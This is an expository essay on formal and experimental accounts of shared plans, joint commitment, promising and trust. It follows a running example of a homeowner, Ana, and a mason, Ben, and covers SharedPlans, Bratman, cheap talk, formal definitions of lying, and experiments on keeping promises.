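*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) models agents who plan and act together. Grosz and Kraus meant the model as a specification for designing computer agents, so it states in detail what each partner must intend and believe. It has separate operators for "intending to" and "intending that".

*Int.To* represents intending to do something. An agent can intend to do only her own actions, and she must believe that she can do them. Grosz and Kraus admit that requiring this belief is too strong and would rather require a minimum chance of success. If the action is complex, she must also be committed to working out how to do it. She can intend it before she has a method, as long as she has some way of finding one, such as phoning her mother for a recipe.

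*Int.Th* represents intending that something be the case, for instance that a partner be able to do his part. It restricts the agent's other plans, because she can't knowingly hold an intention that conflicts with it, but it doesn't directly commit her to working out how he will do his part. It also leads her to consider helping. If she doesn't believe that the intended state holds, but believes that she could bring it about or enable somebody else to, she forms a *potential* intention to do so. This becomes a full intention unless it conflicts with her other plans. In a joint plan, she also considers giving help that her partner could manage without, if it would save her enough effort over the whole activity to be worthwhile.

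In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. They have a complete *SharedPlan* if:

1. They mutually believe that this is how they will make dinner. (Two people mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end.)
2. Each intends that they make dinner, and they mutually believe this.
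3. Kate intends to make the appetizer and has a plan for it, and Dan intends to make the lasagna and has a plan for that.
4. Kate intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna, and Dan intends that Kate be able to make the appetizer.
5. They have a smaller SharedPlan for the dessert.

Suppose they own only one lasagna pan, and Kate thinks of making spinach squares, which also need it. Her intention that they make dinner wouldn't rule this out, since Dan could make spaghetti instead. But she also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna, so she gives up the spinach squares and considers mushroom puffs. If Dan is chopping onions for his sauce and Kate needs one too, he may chop an extra one for her.

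Kate only has to believe that Dan has a recipe and can follow it; she doesn't have to know the recipe herself. This saves a lot of talking, but some conflicts go unnoticed. If Dan's lasagna also needs mushrooms and Kate doesn't know this, she may use them all for her puffs without breaking any rule of the model. Grosz and Kraus think that agents can't realistically tell each other everything, so they leave it to designers to decide how much partners should share.

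### Hiring somebody

Dan can also get Tony to make the noodles for his lasagna in return for an evening of child care. Grosz and Kraus call this *contracting out*. It requires that:

- Dan believes that offering the child care will lead Tony to intend to make the noodles, and that Tony will be able to make them,
- Dan intends to make the offer and, unless this is a simple action, has a plan for making it,
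- Dan intends that Tony be able to make the noodles.

So Dan must not plan anything he knows would get in Tony's way, and he may help Tony find somewhere to hang the noodles to dry. Tony has no similar obligation to Dan. He needn't intend that Dan's lasagna succeed, or even know about the dinner.

Before Ben hurt his wrist, Ana was trying to contract out the wall. The definition requires her to intend only one thing about Ben, that he be *able* to build. She also has to believe, on the strength of her offer, that he *will* build. At a 40% chance she doesn't believe this, so this model, like Khan and Lespérance's, does not describe well someone who makes an offer and arranges her week around an answer she is unsure of.

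Grant, Kraus and Perlis later modeled how an agent hires others, in *A Logic-Based Model of Intentions for Multi-Agent Subcontracting*. In their model, an agent can intend a complex action only once every part of it has an agent who intends to do it. For example, a software assistant has to arrange transport to the airport. It starts with a potential intention, looks for other agents to do what it can't do itself, and forms the full intention only after they tell it that they intend to do their parts.

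Ana and Ben don't get stuck under this rule, each waiting for the other to form an intention first, because the model assumes that every agent is cooperative. Ben asks Ana to clear the rubble, and as long as she believes she can, she intends to do so because he asked. He can then intend to build, and he tells her so. If she cleared rubble only for people who were already committed to building, she would not form that intention when he asked.

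### Plans that fit together

Grosz and Kraus wanted their model to satisfy Bratman's requirements for cooperation: partners must respond to each other, be committed to the joint activity and be committed to supporting each other. Bratman's own account of shared intention is simpler than theirs and uses only individuals' ordinary intentions. Another option is to treat Ana and Ben as a single agent with a mind of its own, though Searle rejects group minds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*.

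Blomberg sets out the version that Bratman gave in 1993. By this account, Ana and Ben share an intention to rebuild the wall if:

1. Ana intends that they rebuild it, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they rebuild it because of both these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Bratman's 2014 book *Shared Agency* also requires Ana and Ben each to believe that they will rebuild the wall if both intentions persist, and that each intention persists only while the other does. The rubble makes their intentions depend on each other in this way.

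The second condition makes their intentions *interlock*. Suppose Ana intends that they rebuild the wall, but plans to hide Ben's car keys on Thursday so that he can't leave before he has finished. She is then trying to get the wall rebuilt in a way that doesn't depend on his intention, so they don't share an intention. The condition also requires subplans that *mesh*, meaning that both people could carry them out together. In Blomberg's example, two people intend to go on holiday together, but one intends to go to parties and the other to take early morning walks. If they know about this clash and neither intends to resolve it, they don't yet share an intention. Ana and Ben needn't have chosen the bricks yet, but each must intend that they end up with plans that mesh.

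This involves less cooperation than it may seem to. Ana may want the wall and Ben the money, just as Kate may cook because she is hungry and Dan because he wants company. Ana and Ben can also bargain hard over the price, but neither can plan to bypass the other.

In another way the account is very demanding, because each person has to think about the other's plans. Blomberg points out that toddlers play together before they seem able to do this. When an adult pretends to spill tea, a child in her second year may pretend to wipe it up. Bratman can accept such cases because he allows that people may share intentions in other ways. *Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill 2016) contrasts Bratman's interconnected plans with *parallel* planning, in which each person plans everybody's actions. Ana and Ben might each work out that she should clear and he should build, without thinking about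 each other's plans. That could coordinate them if they reached the same plan, but Ben would have little protection if Ana's plan were different.

Bratman's conditions describe people who already share an intention, but they don't explain how Ana and Ben come to share one, starting from Tuesday, when neither is willing to go first. Grosz and Hunsberger argue in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* that an account of group activity needs to explain how people make decisions and update their intentions.

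### "I will if you will"

Velleman's account of shared intention starts with what people say to each other. For example, Ana says, "I'll clear the rubble if you'll build the wall," and Ben answers, "I'll build the wall if you'll clear the rubble." Neither of them alone has settled what both will do, but Velleman thinks their statements can settle it, because together the statements represent what Ana and Ben will do and lead them to do it.

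An obvious objection is that the two statements settle nothing. Suppose that by Thursday evening Ana hasn't cleared anything and Ben hasn't come. Ana has kept her word, since she said she would clear the rubble only if Ben built the wall, and Ben has kept his for the same reason. With C for "Ana clears" and B for "Ben builds", they have said:

> (B → C) ∧ (C → B)

This is true if both act and also if neither does. It excludes only the cases in which one of them acts alone.

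But "if you will" may make Ana's commitment depend on Ben's *commitment* rather than his action. She would then mean, "I commit myself to clearing the rubble, provided that you commit yourself to building in the same way." Once Ben has said the matching words, both conditions are met and both people are committed. Each commitment refers to the other, which sounds circular, but contracts often work this way. Two people sign separate copies, and the contract takes effect when both have signed. Anyone can check for both signatures without first working out who is bound by what.

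Another answer is that Ben needn't add a condition of his own. If he replies, "All right, I'll build it," he meets Ana's condition, and she is committed too. He can reasonably commit himself unconditionally because she has already spoken. Whichever answer one prefers, the person who speaks last settles the matter for both, and can do so only because of what the other has said. This also fits the idea that deciding something means settling it, since Ana has decided to let Ben's answer settle what she will do.

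These answers depend on Ana and Ben telling each other what they intend, because a private conditional intention has no equivalent of a signature. If Ana is ready to start as soon as she sees Ben's van, and Ben is ready to come as soon as he sees clear ground, but neither says so, they can both wait until Friday. The answers also depend on each of them taking the other's words as a commitment.

### Driving in convoy

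Even if both people are committed, one may learn something the other doesn't know. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes two drivers, one of whom leads until the other knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe this. If the leader realises he doesn't know where the other man lives, he can no longer intend to lead him there, and nothing in their arrangement stops him from speeding off. If the follower recognises a street and knows his way from there, he may pull over to enjoy the view.

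The arrangement can fail even if neither of these things happens. If the follower has to stop because of engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way. The follower can foresee this, so he may be afraid to stop. Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition of joint commitment under which the convoy would stay together.

They start from Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal for a single agent. The obvious way to extend it to two people is to replace belief with mutual belief, but this fails when one of them privately learns that the goal is impossible. Under the extended definition, both keep the goal until they mutually believe that they have achieved it or never will. Suppose that on Wednesday evening Ana finds a gas pipe under the rubble and realises that nobody can build there by Friday. She must drop the goal, although Ben doesn't yet know about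 the pipe, so by this definition Ana and Ben were never jointly committed.

Levesque and colleagues solve this by requiring only a *weak goal* after the start. In the notation used earlier, with MB for mutual belief between Ana and Ben, Ana has the weak goal φ if:

> (¬Bel φ ∧ Pref Fφ) ∨ (Bel φ ∧ Pref F MB φ) ∨ (Bel G¬φ ∧ Pref F MB G¬φ)

Ana has a *weak goal* toward φ if she is still aiming at φ, if she believes that φ is true and aims to make this mutually believed, or if she believes that φ will never be true and aims to make that mutually believed. Ana and Ben have a *joint persistent goal* if they mutually believe that φ is false and that both want it to be true, and will go on mutually believing that both have at least the weak goal. They keep this last belief until they mutually believe that φ is true, that it never will be, or that their reason for pursuing it has gone.

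When Ana finds the pipe, she drops the wall as a goal and becomes committed to letting Ben know. This duty follows from the definition, so they don't need to agree on it separately, and it also applies when the goal is achieved. Levesque and colleagues think the duty to report success explains why contracts usually call for something one can show the other party, and why it would be strange to hire somebody just to think about something.

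The definition treats pointlessness differently from success and failure. Suppose the wall is meant to keep out a neighbour's dog, and Ana learns that the neighbour has moved away. The wall is still possible and still unbuilt, so only the first part of the weak goal can apply to her. She must go on aiming at the wall until she and Ben mutually believe that the reason for it has gone. The definition doesn't directly give her the goal of telling him, although telling him is the natural way to end her commitment. It would be simpler to add a fourth case, in which she believes that the reason has gone and aims to make this a mutual belief.

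A joint intention requires more than a joint persistent goal. Ana and Ben must be committed to doing the whole job and to mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. This explains why people say "ready" before lifting something heavy and "uh-huh" while they listen to instructions. But neither Ana nor Ben has to intend to do their own part whatever happens. If Ben breaks his arm, Ana may leave the rubble where it is, just as someone would refuse to lift one end of a piano alone.

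Levesque and colleagues assume that partners can always reach the mutual belief they need. This is easy if they are standing in the same garden, but difficult if messages can get lost. Ana texts Ben about the pipe, but doesn't know whether he has read the message. He confirms, but doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived. Each further message leaves its sender with a similar doubt. One confirmation is usually enough for people, but it doesn't establish the mutual belief that the definition requires.

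Mistrust also destroys joint commitment. If Ben suspects Ana doesn't really want the wall, they don't mutually believe that both want it, so they have no joint persistent goal. The same is true if he wants the wall and trusts that she does, but thinks she suspects he doesn't. Each may still have a persistent goal of their own, but Ben can no longer count on hearing about a gas pipe.

### Intentions without a shared goal

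People also adjust to each other's intentions when they have no common aim. Bob decides to watch football at home, so his wife Alice, who dislikes football, decides to visit friends. Grant, Kraus and Wooldridge, in *Intentions in Equilibrium*, use this example to introduce a model that doesn't assume cooperation. Each agent has beliefs and desires, puts a value on having those desires satisfied, and chooses a set of intentions. An intention pairs an action with the result that the agent expects from it. Roughly, the benefit to Ana is:

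> value to Ana of what would be true if everybody's intentions succeeded − cost to Ana of her own actions

Each agent counts only the intentions that she believes people can carry out. A set of intentions is *Nash stable* if no agent could get a larger benefit, judged by her own beliefs, by changing her intentions while everybody else's stayed the same. Grant and colleagues prove that such sets are the Nash equilibria of a corresponding game in which each agent chooses her intentions.

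In the paper's two-agent example, Alice and Bob each want to park near their office. A space is worth 100 to each of them, minus the effort of parking, which is 10 for the easy space and 25 for the awkward one. If each ignored the other, both would choose the easy space and expect a net benefit of 90, but only one car fits. There are two stable sets of intentions. In each, one driver intends to take the easy space and the other intends to take the awkward one. The driver with the awkward space gets 75, but wouldn't gain by trying for the easy space as long as the other driver intends to take it.

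The example works only if the drivers can't give up the belief that only one car fits in the easy space. Agents in the model work out benefits by adding everybody's intended results to their beliefs and giving up beliefs that conflict with those results. With ordinary rules for revising beliefs, a driver who added "we both park in the easy space" would give up the belief that only one car fits there, and would again expect 90.

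The same method applies to the rubble. Suppose a wall by Friday is worth £400 to Ana after she has paid Ben, and clearing the rubble costs her £50 in effort. Ben earns £150 if he builds the wall, and coming on Thursday costs him £80 whether or not he can build.

| | Ben intends to come | Ben intends to stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Ana intends to clear the rubble | Ana £350, Ben £70 | Ana −£50, Ben £0 |
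| Ana intends to leave it | Ana £0, Ben −£80 | Ana £0, Ben £0 |

If both people intend to do their parts, neither gains by changing. The same is true if neither intends to do anything. These are the two cases that "I will if you will" left open. Both people prefer the first, but they can't tell from stability alone which one they will end up in.

Levesque and colleagues compare dropping out of a team at the first suspicion with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Judging by the table, this comparison seems too pessimistic for cases like Ana's. She would rather do her part if Ben does his, so she needs enough confidence in Ben, not a reason to resist temptation. With these figures, she should clear the rubble if she thinks he is more than 12.5% likely to come, but he should come only if he thinks she is more than about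 53% likely to clear it. Ana could give him that confidence by telling him she will clear it, and he has good reason to believe her, since she gains nothing from his coming if the rubble is still there.

Grant and colleagues don't use probabilities. They assume that every agent can see what all the others believe, want and intend, so their model relies on complete openness rather than cooperation. In another of their examples, Alice owns a business and her employee Bob is ill. Alice would like to take a holiday if Bob is well enough to staff the office. Antibiotics would cure him. A homeopathic medicine costs less and wouldn't cure him, but Bob believes it would. If Alice knows what he believes, she expects him to take the homeopathic medicine, and she stays at work. If she assumes that he shares her beliefs, she expects him to take antibiotics and goes on holiday, but he takes the homeopathic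 medicine, stays ill, and leaves the office unstaffed.

Complete openness doesn't always produce stable intentions either. Alice wants to go to the pub tonight unless Bob will be there, and Bob wants to go only if Alice will be there. Whatever they intend, one of them would rather do something else. If Alice tells Bob that she is staying at home and he believes her, he will stay at home too. She would then rather go to the pub, which would make what she told him false.

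## Insincere commitments

Suppose that on Tuesday evening Ben tells Ana, "I'll build your wall on Thursday," although he has already arranged to go fishing that day. He sounds to Ana just like a mason who means it, but his commitment is insincere because he has announced an intention that he doesn't hold. Alice, by contrast, meant what she told Bob about staying at home, at least until he believed her.

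### The intention behind the announcement

Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, use the word "promise" for any apparent intention that an agent has made known to another. Someone who tells a colleague that he will throw a surprise party for a friend has made a promise, although the friend knows nothing about it. Each promise also has an *underlying intention*, which they assume the agent keeps private. They distinguish five kinds of promise by how the announced intention relates to the underlying one.

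| Kind of promise | What Ben has in mind when he says he will build on Thursday |
|---|---|
| real | He is committed to building. |
| incidental | He feels like building as he speaks, but hasn't committed himself. |
| indifferent | He has no intention of building, and no plans that conflict with it. |
| deceptive | He is committed to going fishing. |
| invalid | His arm is in plaster, as Ana knows, so she can tell that he won't be laying bricks. |

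On this account, a deception is a promise combined with an undisclosed, incompatible commitment. If Ben gives up the fishing trip, he is no longer deceiving Ana, but only he knows that anything has changed. He may even build the wall after all, and he would then have kept a promise he made insincerely. Whether he keeps a promise depends on what happens, not on what he intended when he made it, so he could also break a promise he made sincerely.

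The definition of deception seems too narrow for Ana's purposes. If Ben says yes without having decided anything, he has no hidden commitment, so by that definition he isn't deceiving her. But she relies on his having settled the matter, and he hasn't. If intending requires having settled on something, as the planning theory holds, then even the incidental promise is insincere, though Ben may not realise he is misleading anyone.

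### Lies, bullshit, half-truths and silence

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use a logic with operators for belief, intention and communication. With Ben as the speaker and Ana as the hearer, let Tell σ mean that he communicates the statement σ to her. Three of their definitions are then:

> Lie σ = Tell σ ∧ Bel(Ben) ¬σ ∧ Int(Ben) Bel(Ana) σ
>
> Bullshit σ = Tell σ ∧ ¬Bel(Ben) σ ∧ ¬Bel(Ben) ¬σ
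>
> Withhold σ = ¬Tell σ ∧ Bel(Ben) σ ∧ Int(Ben) ¬Bel(Ana) σ

Ben lies if he tells Ana something he believes is false and intends her to believe it, even if it turns out to be true. He bullshits if he has no belief either way about what he tells her. Sakama and colleagues, who take this sense of the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, give the example of a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends buying stocks without knowing whether this is a good idea. Ben withholds information if he believes something, doesn't tell Ana, and intends that she not believe it. He might do this if he meant to come when he spoke on Tuesday, but changed his mind on Wednesday and kept quiet.

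Ben's "yes" is harder to classify when he hasn't decided whether to build. He has no belief about whether he will, so his "yes" is bullshit as a statement about the wall. But it also suggests that he intends to build, and in this logic nobody can bullshit about his own intentions, because the axioms imply that an agent always correctly believes that he has a given intention or that he lacks it. Ben therefore believes that he doesn't intend to build, and if he wants Ana to think he has made up his mind to do so, he is also lying about his intention.

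This stretches the logic a little, since Sakama and colleagues mean their intention operator to represent what somebody is aiming at now, not plans for a later day. People can also be unsure whether they have decided. But applying the logic this way explains why Ben wrongs Ana even when he is undecided. He knows that he hasn't decided, and she would want to know that.

Ben can also mislead her without saying anything he thinks is false. In an example from Sakama and colleagues, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent job. He does, but he believes that the company is about to go bankrupt, and he expects her to conclude that his income is secure. Ben might say, "I've got no other jobs on Thursday, and the bricks are in my yard." This is a *half-truth* if:

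- he believes what he says and intends Ana to believe it,
- he thinks she will conclude from it that he is coming, which she doesn't believe yet as far as he knows,
- he believes that this conclusion is false, doesn't correct it, and intends her to draw it.

A liar need not care whether the hearer believes what he says. A woman who tells a salesman on the phone that she has something on the stove may want him to believe only that she can't talk. If Ben says yes to get Ana off the phone, he may only want her to think that there is nothing left to discuss. Sakama and colleagues call this a lie with an objective. Their definition doesn't require the liar to intend that the hearer believe the lie, but it does require him to intend that she believe something she will infer from it.

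They recommend that agents who are going to be dishonest prefer half-truths to withholding information, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to lies. They add that someone caught telling a half-truth can perhaps still be trusted not to lie. This seems optimistic, because a person who follows their advice tells a half-truth whenever it will work, even when he would otherwise have lied. So if Ana catches Ben in a half-truth, she learns little about whether he would lie. And if she believes him, she is just as badly off on Thursday however he misled her.

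### What Ana stops doing

If Ben had refused on Tuesday, Ana would have kept trying. She could have offered him a bonus or phoned Carl. She does neither because she falsely believes that Ben is already coming, and she now waits for him instead of trying to get him to come.

If Carl was 40% likely to agree, then on the figures used earlier, Ben's refusal would have left her with a chance of getting the wall, worth £160 on average. (All these figures are invented.) His false promise takes away that chance and wastes any effort she puts into clearing the ground for him. An insincere promise can therefore be worse for her than no promise.

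*Decision Taking versus Promise Issuing* (Bergstra, 2013) lists how hearers respond to a promise. They form expectations, consider what would show that the promiser is keeping his word, check whether he is, adjust how far they trust him, and change their own plans. Ana's trouble is that she changes her plans on Tuesday evening but doesn't get the clearest evidence about Ben until Thursday at eight, when he fails to turn up. By then Carl may have taken another job. She would be safer with an earlier sign, such as whether Ben comes on Wednesday to measure the wall.

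Ben needn't wish Ana any harm. Perhaps another customer has offered him a better job but hasn't confirmed it, and he wants Ana to keep Thursday free in case that job falls through. He then has a reason to say yes to her whichever job he expects to do.

### Two tests for an announcement

Economists call talk "cheap" if it costs nothing, binds nobody and can't be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such talk can be believable, though some conclude that nobody should believe it. In their example, an applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, and her employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If high ability would make her bored in the undemanding job and low ability would leave her overwhelmed in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask her. But if she wants the demanding job either way because it pays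 better, the employer learns nothing from her claim to have high ability.

Ignoring talk completely is always consistent with rationality. If the employer ignores what Sally says, she may as well talk nonsense, and if she talks nonsense, the employer is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd as a description of people who share a language. They think hearers start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed.

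They propose two tests for announcements about what the speaker is going to do. An announcement is *self-committing* if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the hearer believes it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the hearer to believe it when, and only when, it is true. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and Susan says which restaurant she is going to. Her announcement is self-committing because Roberto will go there if he believes her, and she will then want to go there too. It is also self-signalling because she would want him to believe her if she were going there, but not if she were going somewhere else.

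In the earlier example where Ana had to clear the rubble first, Ben's announcement was also both self-committing and self-signalling. If she believed him and cleared it, he would gain £70 by coming. If he planned to stay away, it made no difference to him whether she cleared it, so he had no reason to mislead her. But if he wants her as a reserve, he wants her to believe him whatever he plans, so his announcement isn't self-signalling. It isn't self-committing either if he prefers the other job to the wall at the usual price.

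A large enough bonus, payable when the wall is finished, would make his announcement self-committing. The announcement still wouldn't be self-signalling, because he would want Ana to wait even if he planned to take the other job. To learn what he plans, she needs to see him do something that would cause him too much trouble if he weren't coming. For instance, if he leaves his cement mixer in her garden on Wednesday, he can't use it anywhere else on Thursday without fetching it.

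### Stag and rabbits

An announcement can also be self-committing without being self-signalling. Robert Aumann gave an example in 1990, which Farrell and Rabin retell as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who must each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. They can catch a stag only if they both hunt it, and a hunter who goes after rabbits does slightly better if the other isn't competing for them. Artemis's payoff comes first.

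| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis and Calliope do best if they both hunt stag, but hunting stag is risky. If p is the probability that Calliope hunts stag, Artemis expects 9p from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p, from hunting rabbits. Hunting stag is better only if 9p > 7 + p, which means p > 7/8.

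Suppose Artemis says, "I'm going to hunt stag." If Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the announcement is self-committing. But even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She therefore has a reason to make the announcement whatever she plans. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag gives neither hunter any information about what the other will do.

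Farrell and Rabin think this argument has force but suspect that talking would help a good deal. Artemis has no reason to go after rabbits once she expects Calliope to believe her. Both hunters can rationally act on such announcements if each thinks the other takes them seriously, or ignore them if each thinks the other ignores them. Logic alone doesn't determine which will happen.

Talk is less useful in the prisoner's dilemma. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners each choose how hard to work. A partner's promise to work hard fails both tests, because she has no incentive to keep it even if the other believes her, and she wants the other to work hard whatever she plans to do herself.

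### How much a promise should change Ana's mind

Aumann's point is easier to apply to Ben with probabilities. Suppose that before he says anything, Ana gives a probability of 0.6 that he intends to build if she asks him. Call him sincere in that case and insincere otherwise. Suppose also that a sincere Ben always promises to come, and that an insincere Ben promises with probability q. By Bayes' rule, once he has promised, the probability that he is sincere is:

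> 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4q)

If insincere masons always promise, q is 1 and the probability stays at 0.6. Ana learns nothing, because she would have heard the same words either way. If they promise half the time, the probability rises to 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If they never promise, it rises to 1. It reaches the 7/8 that a stag hunter needs only if insincere masons promise no more than about 21% of the time.

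The self-signalling test concerns q. If an insincere Ben wouldn't want Ana to believe him, he has no reason to promise, and q is low. If he would want her to believe him, as in Aumann's game, q may be as high as 1. A refusal can also be very useful to Ana. With q at one half, Ben fails to promise only when he is insincere, so a refusal tells Ana that she must look elsewhere.

Whether 0.6 is high enough depends on what Ana is deciding. It is far above the 12.5% at which clearing the rubble becomes worthwhile. But suppose a mason in the next town would keep Thursday free for a fee of £120, and would certainly build the wall at Ben's price if Ben didn't come. If a wall by Friday is worth £400 to Ana, and everyone who is sincere turns up and nobody else does, she should pay the fee as long as Ben is less than 70% likely to come. So she should pay it at 0.6 but not at 0.75. If an insincere Ben's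 promise has raised her estimate to 0.75, she won't pay the fee and will have no wall by Friday.

### What people do after they announce a move

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested Aumann's argument in Barcelona with 252 people, mostly students. They played ten rounds in changing, anonymous pairs. In the main version, one member of each pair marked her intended move on a slip of paper, and then both chose their moves. Charness used three sets of payoffs, one of them Aumann's multiplied by ten, in pesetas. Across the three sets, the minimum probability of a partner's cooperation that made cooperating worthwhile ranged from 2/3 to 7/8.

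Across the three sets, 95% of senders announced that they would cooperate, and 94% of these did. When the sender announced cooperation, both players cooperated in about 90% of pairs. People took the announcements seriously, since with Aumann's own payoffs both players cooperated 86% of the time, compared with 17% when nobody could send a message.

With Aumann's payoffs, receivers had only just enough reason to believe the senders who announced cooperation. By Charness's counts, 79 of these 89 senders kept their word, or 89%, barely above the 87.5% needed to justify believing them. Two more broken promises would have made believing them a mistake. Senders also had little temptation to lie, since one who played safe gained only 10 pesetas, about seven US cents, from being believed.

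Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written, and found that they didn't. Senders announced cooperation in 79% of cases, but only about one in ten of those senders cooperated, and the receivers mostly didn't believe them. A sender who expected the receiver to cooperate would gain 30 pesetas by breaking her word, whereas with Aumann's payoffs she would lose 10. The announcements weren't self-signalling in either game, so the contrast suggests that people care more about whether an announcement is self-committing. It may therefore be most useful for Ana to ask whether Ben would still want to come once she had believed him.

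The order in which the speaker chooses her move and her message also seems to matter. Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if she chooses her move first. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, describes a version in which senders did this and receivers knew it. Senders still announced cooperation 82% of the time, but both players cooperated in only 46% of those cases. Of the six groups, two cooperated almost always and two almost never. Charness couldn't distinguish the results statistically from those without messages, though with so few groups the test would detect only large differences.

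Standard game theory doesn't explain this effect, because the receiver doesn't know the sender's move in either version. One explanation is that a sender's announcement can influence her own choice if she hasn't decided yet, since she expects the receiver to act on it. A sender who has already chosen can only report her choice or misreport it. If this is right, it is better for Ana to phone Ben before he has decided about Thursday.

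Other evidence is less encouraging. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, let both players send messages at the same time, in a game where cooperating also pays only if the other player's probability of cooperating is above 7/8. According to Charness, 81% of their messages announced cooperation, but players cooperated only 42% of the time, up from 19% without messages. When both players in a pair had announced cooperation, they followed through half the time. In a similar game where a player who chose the safe move had nothing to gain from the other's cooperation, they did so 96% of the time, as Aumann's argument would predict.

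Charness suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that written slips may be more credible than messages on a computer, or that the groups of students had different expectations of each other. These experiments show that self-serving announcements can carry information, but the amount varies greatly between settings.

### Why people keep promises

People also keep promises that they would earn more by breaking, so payoffs don't explain everything. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) reports an experiment on this, using a game that resembles hiring Ben. One player, A, chooses whether to trust the other, B. If A doesn't, both get a fixed amount. If A does, B can either roll a die, which gives A a good chance of gaining from having trusted B, or refuse to roll and keep more for himself. *Supplement to "Promises and Partnership"* (Charness and Dufwenberg,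 2006) lists the treatments, which varied the fixed amount between 5 and 7 for each player and whether A, B or nobody could send a message. The experimenters also asked the players about their beliefs.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect of promises by *guilt aversion*. On this account, people dislike letting others down, so what they do depends on what they think others expect. B knows that his promise raises A's expectations, so he would feel guilty about refusing to roll. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a rerun under a double-blind procedure, designed to remove the concern that players behave well to protect their reputation with the experimenter. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

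Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, tested whether people keep promises because of guilt aversion or for a simpler reason, that they want to keep their word whatever anyone expects. He found that changes in what people thought others expected to receive could not explain the effect of promises, and concluded that people seem to value keeping a promise for its own sake.

Ismayilov separated the two explanations by withholding some of the messages in a version of the same game. If A never sees B's promise, the promise can't have raised A's expectations.

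| | B behaved trustworthily without promising | B behaved trustworthily after promising |
|---|---|---|
| message delivered | 45% | 59% |
| message not delivered | 11% | 39% |

The gap between people who promised and people who didn't was larger when the message never arrived. Guilt about disappointing others' expectations can't easily explain this on its own, and Ismayilov takes it as evidence that people feel committed by their promises. But the gap could also arise because people who would be trustworthy anyway are more willing to promise.

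What Ana should do depends on which explanation is right. If Ben wants to avoid letting her down, she should make sure he knows that she has turned down a lunch for him and isn't looking for anyone else. If he cares about keeping his word, she should get him to promise. If trustworthy masons are just more willing to promise, his promise is still good evidence, provided he makes it freely. But if she presses him until he says yes, an insincere Ben becomes more likely to promise too, and the figure of 0.75 falls back towards 0.6.

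## Sincere commitments that may fail

Suppose now that Ben sincerely tells Ana on Tuesday evening that he intends to build her wall on Thursday. He may still fall ill, forget, or decide on Wednesday that the job isn't worth it. His commitment is then sincere but unreliable, because he may not carry it out. Ana needs to know what could go wrong before Thursday, and she can't learn that by checking whether he is telling the truth.

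### Ability, opportunity and will

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that trusting someone with a task consists mostly of having certain beliefs about him. To trust Ben with the wall, Ana has to believe that he can build it, that he intends to, and that he won't change his mind. She also has to believe that she needs him, or at least does better with him than without. They add that she should believe he is confident of his own ability, since it is hard to trust somebody who doesn't trust himself.

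They combine some of these beliefs into a degree of trust between 0 and 1:

> degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Each factor measures how sure Ana is of one thing. Opportunity covers circumstances outside Ben, such as the weather and the state of his van. Ability covers his skill and strength. The other two, that he intends to build and that he will stick to it, make up his will. If Ana is 90% sure of three factors and 96% sure of the fourth, these small doubts combine to bring her degree of trust down to only about 0.7.

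Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent, which they often aren't. If Ben's back hurts, he is less able to lay bricks and also more likely to call the job off. Ana then counts the same bad back twice and trusts him less than she should.

Forgetting is hard to place in this scheme. If Ben forgets about Thursday, he still has his skill and hasn't changed his mind. He is like Bratman cycling past the bookstore where he meant to stop. Persistence is the closest factor, but Ben would need a reminder rather than the bonus that might help if he were having second thoughts.

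Castelfranchi and Falcone argue against the economist Oliver Williamson, who thought that talk of trust adds nothing to the analysis of business beyond calculated risk. They agree that he would be right if trust were just a probability, but they say people also want to know what the probability is based on. In their example, an anxious father wants to know whether his daughter is safe with a boy from his son's school. He asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than the probability of an assault.

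They give two reasons why the basis matters. First, different doubts have different remedies. If Ana doubts the weather, she can put up a tarpaulin, and if she doubts Ben's enthusiasm, she can pay him more. Second, people may decide differently at the same odds. For instance, they may rely on a man they have doubts about if his task is easy, but not on an excellent man whose task is nearly impossible. People may well decide this way, but that doesn't show they are right to. Whether they are right depends on what else they could do if things went wrong.

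### What Ana has to revise

Ana has made plans that depend on Ben, and she may have to change them when she hears bad news. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) models this kind of change. Following a proposal by Yoav Shoham, it represents an agent's beliefs and intentions in a *belief-intention database* and gives rules for updating that database.

An intention in this model is one of the agent's own actions paired with a time, and she can intend only one action for any given time. On Wednesday at noon, Ana intends to:

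- clear the rubble on Wednesday evening,
- let Ben in on Thursday,
- plant roses against the new wall on Saturday.

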